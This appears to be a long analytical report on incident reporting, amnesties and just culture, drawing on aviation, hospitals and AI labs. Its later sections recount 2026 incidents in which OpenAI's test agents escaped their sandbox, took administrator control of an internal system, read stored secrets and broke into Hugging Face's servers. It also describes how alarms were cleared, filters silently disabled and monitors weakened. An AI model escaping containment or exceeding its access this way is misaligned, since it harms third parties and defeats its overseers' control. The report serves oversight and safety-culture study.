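| Legal duties | We may have to tell clients, regulators or the people whose data was involved. |
| The day after | From 1 April you can use the new approved assistant, and we will check work laptops for uploads to other AI sites. |

The amnesty should cover only violations from before the company announced it. Otherwise, staff can upload whatever they like until the amnesty ends and then report it. Someone who still depends on an unapproved tool needs a separate arrangement, such as permission to keep using it without client data until the company reviews the tool.

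A promise about how the company will use the information is easy to break by accident. A manager who learns from a report that someone wrote all their analyses with AI may remember it at the next pay review. It is safer to keep names from line managers unless the employee wants credit. O'Connor warns that using the list of disclosures to punish people would destroy the trust that the amnesty built. Punishing them would also make the next amnesty useless, since k would include the risk that the company is lying.

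An employer can forgive only violations of its own rules. O'Connor advises limiting the immunity to those and excluding independent breaches of the law. The Law Society of Ireland's *Shadow AI in Legal Practice* notes that putting client data into a third party's tool may breach the solicitor's personal duty of confidentiality, and that sharing privileged material with an AI company may waive the client's right to keep it out of court. A law firm can't guarantee a solicitor "no consequences", because a client, court or regulator could still impose them.

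The company also has to read self-reports as they arrive, because some may reveal a personal-data breach. Under EU data-protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of such a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company should tell employees before they fill in the form that it may have to notify the regulator, even though this will put some of them off.

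After the closing date, the company has to decide quickly what to do with each tool, because an employee who discloses one and waits months for an answer will probably not disclose the next. The Law Society suggests that a firm either block the tool, adopt it, keep it once a proper contract and policy are in place, or monitor it for up to 30 days while the firm finds out more. Lee suggests letting staff use AI with public information immediately, doing a check of about 15 minutes for ordinary internal material, and requiring an answer within two or three weeks for sensitive data.

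The company also needs a rule for employees who break the policy and want to admit it. A permanent amnesty would let them break it without penalty as long as they confessed, while full punishment would give them no reason to confess. As a compromise, the company could reduce the penalty for employees who report a violation before it finds out, and reduce it further if they report within a day, when a leak may still be repairable. The reduction could shrink with each repeat violation, so that employees can't keep breaking the rule and rely on confessing to get a light penalty.

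This standing discount is more useful to AI labs than an amnesty. An amnesty could help a lab that is introducing new safety documentation find out which tests its teams skipped under the old system. But if a researcher accidentally gives a model a route out of its sandbox, the lab needs to know within minutes. The researcher shouldn't wait for the next amnesty or have to calculate p × s before reporting the mistake. For an honest mistake like this, the lab should set r at zero, because the researcher gained nothing from it and any delay does the lab great harm.

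## What makes people report incidents honestly?

People report more incidents when they know what counts as one and trust that reporting it won't hurt them. US aviation has run a reporting system on that principle for fifty years, and it now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. But a 2012 review found that reporting systems in US hospitals captured only about 14% of cases of harm to patients. Several AI labs have published procedures for raising concerns, although there is no good evidence yet on whether their staff trust them.

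### Why reporting differs from confessing

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

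Other airlines needed to know that the instruction was easy to misunderstand, but not who had been flying. An organisation that collects incident reports mainly wants to know what made a mistake easy to make, while one that invites confessions also wants to know who broke the rule.

Violators and witnesses also have different reasons to report incidents. In the previous section's formula, violators weigh the penalty for confessing against the expected penalty for staying silent. A witness who did nothing wrong faces neither penalty, so they will report if the benefit to them outweighs the trouble and embarrassment. More checks and harsher sanctions won't change that decision. To persuade witnesses, an employer has to make reporting less trouble or show that earlier reports led to repairs.

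Witnesses matter most for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A near miss leaves no injured patient or angry client, so if the only person who noticed it stays silent, nobody else is likely to find out.

### How the aviation system works

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to pay for a reporting system but asked the space agency NASA to run it. NASA can't punish pilots, so they have less to fear from telling it about a mistake. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has operated since April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens to a report:

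1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else fills in a form, which includes a strip that identifies them.
2. NASA staff check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For any other report, staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They stamp it with the time and send it back without keeping a copy.
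4. They delete everything else that might identify the reporter or anyone named in the report.
5. NASA's experts look for hazards, publish what they learn and alert organisations that can fix the problem.

The returned strip proves that the reporter filed, which can save them from a penalty. If the FAA learns about the violation from another source, it can still record it, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if the case meets four conditions. The violation must have been accidental. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the reporter in violation during the previous five years. The reporter must have filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

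The FAA promises not to use any ASRS report in enforcement unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. A pilot who deliberately broke a rule can therefore safely report it to NASA, but gets no waiver if the FAA hears about the violation from someone else.

AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that pilots often file reports with NASA to qualify for a waiver of FAA penalties. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, the FAA has a 2% chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000. The waiver is then worth $200 on average. Filing can be worthwhile even when detection is rare because a report to NASA, unlike an ordinary confession, doesn't alert the enforcer to a violation it might never have discovered.

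An employer could copy this by paying an outside organisation to receive reports about AI, remove the names and give each reporter a receipt. If the security team later discovered the same mistake, the employee could show the receipt and avoid a warning.

Removing names from incident reports protects people less in small groups. If six people at a lab run a training job, a description of what went wrong on Tuesday night may reveal who wrote it. Those six need a promise about how the lab will treat them more than they need anonymity. A system shared by several labs would hide people better and could pass on the kind of warning that TWA's pilots never got, but each lab would have to let its competitors learn about its near misses.

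### Did the reports make flying safer?

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA credits it with contributing to several changes in how pilots work, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight.

NASA runs ASRS and was celebrating its anniversary, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over those fifty years, and nobody appears to have run a trial that gave only some airlines a reporting system. The case for ASRS rests on specific hazards that somebody reported and somebody else fixed. Those fixes are decent evidence that the reports are useful, but they can't show how many lives the reports saved.

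The number of reports can't show whether flying is getting safer either, because it depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose a company's staff report 15% of its 200 AI incidents one year and 30% of its 150 incidents the next. Reports rise from 30 to 45, even though incidents fall by a quarter.

In aviation, too, a fall in reports can be hard to interpret. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, wrote that fewer reports were reaching a programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation. The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer or that winter weather had raised the earlier figures, but cautioned that employees might have stopped taking part. Reports to NASA had stayed high, at about 11,000 a month, which makes the last explanation more likely.

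### What hospitals miss

Measuring what share of incidents people report requires another way to find those incidents. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for hospitals. It identified cases of harm in a nationally representative sample of patients on Medicare (public insurance mainly for older people) discharged in October 2008, then asked the hospitals for their incident reports on those cases.

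HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimates that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only 14% of patient harm events, although all 189 hospitals surveyed had such a system. For about 61% of events, staff saw nothing they thought they should report. For another 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but did not this time.

These figures suggest that confusion about what to report prevented more reports than fear did. However, the explanations came from hospital administrators, who may not know when a nurse kept quiet out of fear. Some of the harm was also unavoidable, so staff had an understandable reason not to consider it an incident.

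Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events in the sample but changed a policy after only five of them. A nurse who has filed several reports and never seen a change might reasonably stop filing them.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the earlier review with patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals captured about half of the harm events, up from 14%, but the improvement is smaller than it looks because the newer review also counted events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that reviews of medical records and real-time monitoring flagged most of the captured events. The hospitals' systems were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. Staff didn't consider 46% of the missed events to be harm.

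In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services recommended giving hospitals a list of events that staff might report. Employers could give their staff a similar list for AI, because an employee who corrects a chatbot's invented figure before sending a document probably won't think of it as an incident. The list could include that example and others from the employer's own work, such as an AI agent deleting a file it wasn't asked to touch.

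### Why better-led nursing teams recorded more errors

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson that found higher rates of detected drug errors in hospital units where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74). Edmondson had expected units with better leadership to make fewer errors. The study covered eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit.

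The higher error rates under good managers are more likely to reflect staff's willingness to report errors than errors caused by the managers. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports. For errors that also turned up in charts, where detection depends less on nurses reporting them, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception.

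Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse in a punitive unit who felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making an error. Managers of the more open units told staff about their own mistakes. Edmondson described this openness as a feature of small work groups rather than whole organisations, so two teams under the same company policy could report very differently.

Eight units are too few to be sure that the two correlations really differ. The study also can't show that open units made fewer errors, because Edmondson could count only detected errors. But it gives a strong reason not to reward the department with the fewest reported AI incidents, which may be the one where people are most afraid to report them.

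### Where does honest error end?

Organisations that want reports usually can't promise that nobody will be punished. Just culture is a policy that protects people who report honest errors but still sanctions recklessness and intentional harm. SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, reproduces the European definition, which protects actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but excludes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts.

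Real cases often fall between these categories. Suppose an engineer opens a connection out of a sandbox to fetch missing software, as the whole team does when a deadline is near, and then forgets to close it. The engineer opened the connection on purpose but left it open by accident. One manager might see a wilful violation, and another might see a bad procedure that everyone has to work around.

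In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) argues that no definition can settle such cases in advance, because terms like "negligence" depend on someone's judgement of what is normal and reasonable. The important question is who makes that judgement. In one of the paper's examples, New Zealand prosecutors charged a surgeon with manslaughter after three patients died. An investigator could also have asked why the hospital had no proper quality control, or why the surgeon had only medical students to help with operations, since punishing the surgeon would fix neither problem.

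Reporting can fall quickly when people fear that the wrong person will judge what they report. Dekker cites a case in which incident reports fell by 50% after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. This is a single case without a comparison group, but it fits Edmondson's findings.

The main objection to protecting people who make mistakes is that it also protects people who are careless. The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost made this case in a 2009 commentary, summarised in PSNet's *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*. They proposed penalties, mostly temporary bans on treating patients, for staff who repeatedly ignored known safety practices such as washing their hands. Wachter told MDedge that "no blame" is right for innocent slips, but that hand-washing rates stayed around 50% partly because there was no penalty for ignoring the rule.

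Wachter and Pronovost are right that some conduct deserves a penalty, but an employer can penalize people without using their own reports against them. A hospital can watch whether staff wash their hands, and the FAA can act on violations it discovers itself. The objection is therefore a strong argument against promising never to punish careless acts, but a weak one against promising not to punish people based on what they report.

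Somebody still has to judge the engineer who left the connection open. A lab could give such cases to a small panel that includes someone who does the same job. The panel should decide whether the conduct was reckless before it learns how much damage resulted, because a bad outcome makes a choice look more foolish than it did at the time.

### How staff at AI labs can raise concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, for example because a safeguard is too weak. Staff can take either kind of report to the Compliance team or to an anonymous line that OpenAI opened in 2024.

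When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigates credible allegations and normally gives an update within 30 days. When someone raises a safety concern, Compliance asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. The policy states that this process is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline.

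This approach suits disagreements about whether a safeguard is good enough, since competent researchers can differ. It suits a skipped safety test less well, because a witness often can't tell whether a colleague skipped the test on purpose, which is misconduct, or forgot, which is a safety concern. OpenAI could avoid the problem by applying the misconduct deadlines to every suspected breach of a safety procedure.

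OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, but contains no equivalent of the FAA's waiver. Researchers therefore know that OpenAI has promised to protect them if they report someone else's mistake, but not how it will treat their own mistakes if they report them.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for previously sending reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Putting Compliance in charge reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, since Compliance also works for OpenAI. Staff can go to government authorities without telling OpenAI first, but OpenAI prohibits them from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

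Anthropic's anonymous channel covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of powerful models. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that other kinds of misconduct fall under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published at the time. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a February 2026 update added more ways to report, including a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Being able to ask should help, because Anthropic issued four new versions of the policy between February and May 2026, and an employee may not know what the latest one requires.

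Anthropic also disclosed some of its own breaches when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of others. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, so they were fairly easy to admit, but the disclosure still shows staff that the company can acknowledge a breach without a scandal.

Other labs vary widely. Seven experts graded nine companies on governance and accountability, a category that includes whistleblowing, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

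| Company | Grade for governance and accountability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The index found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It rated Meta's written policy as reasonable but undermined by how Meta enforces an agreement not to criticise the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, a British member of parliament said in 2025 that a former Facebook executive faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order Meta had obtained. Meta said in its defence that the executive had signed the agreement voluntarily. Current employees who follow the case may give more weight to the risk of a fine than to the written policy.

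The index also criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development. This affects what employees can report, because a channel for breaches covers only what the policy requires. An employee who thought a training run should stop might have been able to report a violation under the old version but only express an opinion under the new one.

These grades mostly reflect what companies publish and how they answered a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, although outside experts did the grading. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed seven labs and similarly found wide differences in scope, protection and the independence of whoever reviews the reports.

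None of this shows whether staff know about the channels or trust them. AIWI has announced an anonymous survey of employees at six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but has not yet published the results. It will monitor how respondents complete the survey to check that they are genuine. The people most worried about exposure may therefore not take part, which would make staff look more trusting than they are. But people with a grievance may be especially keen to answer.

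### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to governments. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises them for lab staff.

| Rules | Kind of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
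| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breach, such as stolen model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

SB 53 also influences how labs design their internal reporting channels. It gives special protection to employees in California whose job involves assessing or managing risk when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people within the company who can act on it. Labs with revenue above $500 million must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on the investigation.

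Other employees in California must rely on an older labour law that protects anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting lawbreaking. LawAI points out that this law covers reports within a company as well as to the government. The law matters for AI safety because SB 53 makes a large lab's published safety framework legally binding, so an engineer who reports a breach of the framework is reporting lawbreaking.

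Signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks, and to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. Kodama and Chen say enforceable protection starts in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. According to OpenAI's policy, EU law can also protect contractors, job applicants and former staff, but it covers disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances.

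Kodama and Chen describe New York's RAISE Act as otherwise quite similar to SB 53, but it may not protect employees in the same way. They also suggest talking to a lawyer before reporting anything, even internally. This is sensible for someone accusing a lab of endangering the public, but people who feel they need a lawyer to mention a near miss probably won't mention it. A lab could make reporting easier by promising all its staff the same protection, wherever they work and whatever their job.

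### When reporting outward discourages reporting inward

A duty to tell the government about incidents can make people less willing to tell their employer. California's SB 53 gives a lab 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a manager may prefer not to hear about one. An employee may hesitate to write a note that could start an official inquiry into a colleague's work. The law allows fines of up to $1 million both for failing to report an incident and for breaking the lab's own safety framework, so an honest report could reveal something else the lab can be fined for, such as a skipped test.

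Nobody appears to have measured whether AI laws have this effect, but hospitals often ignore similar duties even when they know about the harm. In the review of patients from 2018, hospitals had captured 94 events, 15 of which fell under federal or state reporting requirements, and they reported only five of those 15, according to Fierce Healthcare.

Labs can reduce the problem by separating the decision to report internally from the decision to notify a government. Staff would report anything unusual, and a small team would decide whether the law requires the lab to pass it on. The lab could truthfully tell staff that most near misses will stay inside the company, because California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already begun. When the lab does have to notify a government, it can leave out the reporter's name unless the law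 requires it.

Regulators can help too. The FAA's 10 days to report can start when a pilot should have known about a violation, even if they didn't. A similar rule for labs would give managers less reason to avoid asking questions. Regulators could also promise not to fine a lab for a near miss that it promptly reports. A 2003 European aviation directive similarly barred governments from prosecuting people who report incidents, except in cases of gross negligence. Dekker objects that the same government's courts decide what counts as gross negligence. The FAA's conditions are easier to predict because a pilot can check most of them before filing. A regulator could set a similar condition for labs by excluding those that had broken the same rule in the previous five years.

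## What happened when AI labs' own procedures were tested in 2026?

Safety procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic failed for weeks or months before the labs acted, although nobody is known to have deliberately broken a rule. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs but let the work continue, and Anthropic ran a large platform without realising that a safety filter was off. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers for disputed reasons, which may make other staff less willing to report problems.

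### How OpenAI missed its own warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report lists what its staff knew and when.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
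| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face. |
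| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to investigate and start shutting down the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. |

The leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage lacked information that their colleagues already had. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that they did not know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. One team had seen an agent using the board in late May, and the responders on 27 June had identified it again. Without that history, the leaders treated the compromised system as a security incident but did not see its wider implications. The tests restarted once staff had repaired the system.

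Nobody outside OpenAI knows why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report doesn't include any employee's reasoning. A test of hacking ability sets off hacking alarms, so the responders may have considered this alarm explained once they knew which test had caused it. We also don't know how many alerts they handled that month. If there were hundreds and all the others had been harmless, a careful person could have made the same decision.

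OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It is now writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may stop the work. This suggests that in June the on-call staff had no clear rule to follow. Threatening to punish them would not have helped, because they lacked instructions and context rather than motivation.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to blaming the incident on "rogue" agents. They want the official inquiries, including one by a US Senate subcommittee and several by state attorneys general, to examine management's decisions as well as the models. The timeline supports them, since people at OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the break-in. But Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked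 real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's managers.

### Why pausing is now the default

In August OpenAI changed what staff should do when they are unsure whether an alarm is real. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

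Telling staff to "err on the side of caution" instead would still leave them to decide how sure to be before pausing. Suppose a pause costs the lab $1 million and a serious breach would cost $500 million. The lab should then pause whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.2%. But the engineer on call has to face annoyed colleagues after a needless pause, and might want to be 30% sure first. Urging caution might lower that to 20%, which is still a hundred times too high. Under the new rule, the engineer would pause unless they were sure they should continue.

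The default also protects whoever orders the pause, because they can now point to the procedure. Anyone who stopped the test on 27 June would have had to defend a personal judgement to colleagues with a deadline.

There is no direct evidence yet that the rule works better than urging people to comply. Defaults strongly affect some other decisions, such as whether people join a workplace pension, while the tax letters that appealed to people's sense of duty mostly had little effect. But the pension results may not carry over to AI labs, because pension savers don't have a launch date to meet.

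On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents inside OpenAI's own systems started reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for other systems. A pause at 12:33, 30 minutes after the alert, would have prevented that. A quick pause might also have limited the damage at Hugging Face a week earlier, if an alarm had gone off at OpenAI then. The agents did much of their work in that breach within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

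Whether the rule would have helped on 27 June depends on what counts as a false alarm. The responders that day correctly identified the test that had set off the alert, so if an alarm is false whenever someone can explain it, they could honestly have cleared this one under the new rule too. The rule needs to define an alarm as false only if no model crossed the boundary. It would also help if someone outside the team running the test had to agree that the alarm was false.

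Too many false alarms could weaken the rule. Suppose a lab gets 40 highest-priority alarms a month, all false, and staff can clear 90% in time. The lab then pauses four runs a month unnecessarily, which is tolerable. With 400 alarms, it would pause 40 runs a month, and researchers would press staff to clear alarms faster or make the monitor less sensitive. A lab can watch for this by having someone re-examine a random sample of cleared alarms.

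OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored mainly the activities it considered riskiest and left some training and tests unmonitored. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools. Some of this monitoring relies on reading the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect what the model is trying to do (Fortune, 2026).

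EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), citing the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. According to the company's document, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In June, a similar warning sign had not been enough to stop a single test. But several governments were investigating OpenAI during the pause, so it is weaker evidence of what the company will do once scrutiny fades.

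### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, explains that this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

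The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so dangerous requests left no trace that a reviewer would see, and a platform with no filter looked the same as one where nobody made such requests.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out someone with bad intentions, so such a person could probably have got a job at one.

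Anthropic did not look at the contractor platforms when it assessed its risks in February 2026. After discovering the gap, it used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read everything people had typed during the period.

| Source of the high-risk transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 |
| Deliberate attempts to test the model's safety | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
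| Total | 1,197 |

Staff then read the remaining 62 and found no case in which the model gave an attacker usable help. This is reassuring if Sonnet 5 detected most of the dangerous requests. The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the discovery also led Anthropic to retroactively raise its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, although none of the ratings it revised rose above "low".

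Deterrence would not have helped here, because nobody chose to break a rule and nobody knew there was anything to report. Regular testing would have helped. If Anthropic had sent each platform one harmless message a week that a working filter should block, it would have found the fault within seven days. Someone could also have asked why the log was empty. A working log should have recorded many of the more than 1,100 high-risk transcripts that came from Anthropic's own teams and from people testing the model's safety.

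Deployers can make the same mistake. A hospital might install software to block patient records from reaching public chatbots, see no alerts for six months, and conclude that its staff are careful. It should first try to upload a fake record to check that the software catches it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gives the company credit for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, assuming it has not left out the worst, which is hard for an outsider to check. Still, this admission produced embarrassing headlines, and a company that only wanted to look honest could have admitted to something minor, like the late and incomplete tests Anthropic disclosed in an earlier review.

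### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

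OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers after a "thorough investigation" found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

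The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they followed the company's working norms and that some of the policies were still being developed at the time. Each had a different story:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Korbak says OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason for dismissing him.
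- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident, and says she told the executive within minutes.

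The three also deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models are to monitor.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A company can have a clear written policy that its staff routinely interpret loosely, with their managers' knowledge. An employee who does likewise is following the norms while violating the policy. Many users of shadow AI are in the same position.

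Several facts that would settle the matter aren't public. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its specific reasons for the firings, although it told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Outsiders don't know what information the three shared, which rules covered it, whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs, or whether Wang's report of her own mistake counted for or against her. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, since employers often can't discuss former staff in public and the details might be confidential.

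The people still at OpenAI have to decide what to do without those facts. Suppose an engineer opens a confidential file by mistake. After reading Wang's account, the engineer thinks that reporting the mistake carries a 2% chance of dismissal, which would cost them $300,000. Reporting therefore costs $6,000 on average. Staying silent may carry a 0.5% chance of being found out and dismissed, which costs $1,500 on average. So the engineer stays silent, even if OpenAI dismissed Wang for something else.

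An unexplained punishment can also deter conduct that the company wants. If staff know that OpenAI dismissed someone for sending METR a particular secret document, they will stop sending such documents, but if they know only that the dismissal involved talking to METR, their safest response is to talk to METR less. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have already made former coworkers afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published an independent measurement of the effect, but the air traffic controllers reacted the same way, reporting fewer incidents after a prosecution.

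OpenAI could reduce the damage without revealing anything private. It could tell its staff which rule applies to conversations with outside safety groups and give examples of what they may share. It could also promise never to dismiss anyone for reporting an accidental breach, which would require no change if that was already its practice. Giving the three researchers a written explanation and a chance to reply would meet two of the basic requirements of procedural justice. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, and the letter claims that OpenAI never put one rumoured accusation to the researchers.

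### Do the labs' leaders keep their own rules?

Researchers are more likely to accept strict rules if their leaders also follow inconvenient ones. Most leading labs have published a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three disputed breaches that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had recorded by spring 2026.

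| Company | What the framework required | What the company did | The company's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misbehaviour by any model rated "High" for hacking ability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, which had that rating, while acknowledging that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant for models that can also work alone for long periods |
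| Google | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | Released a Deep Think update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and pointed to the older model's evaluations | The older evaluations applied, and it had also run additional ones |
| xAI | No release of a model that lies more than half the time on a specific test | Released a coding model that scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |

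In each case, the company argued that the rule did not cover what it had done. An employee who pastes a summary into a chatbot because the policy mentions only files is making the same kind of argument. Such arguments are sometimes good, but xAI's looks the weakest, because the company had set a plain numerical limit just a week earlier and could easily have exempted coding models then. An employee has to convince a manager, but these companies could decide for themselves because no independent body could rule on the dispute before the release.

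OpenAI's internal process has a similar weakness. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, but company leadership can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's September guidelines include a veto for senior safety staff, which would be stronger protection if the company uses it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds, changing the rule rather than breaking it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defending the change. Karnofsky said the old version put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think it had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that it made no sense for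 the company to bind only itself while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

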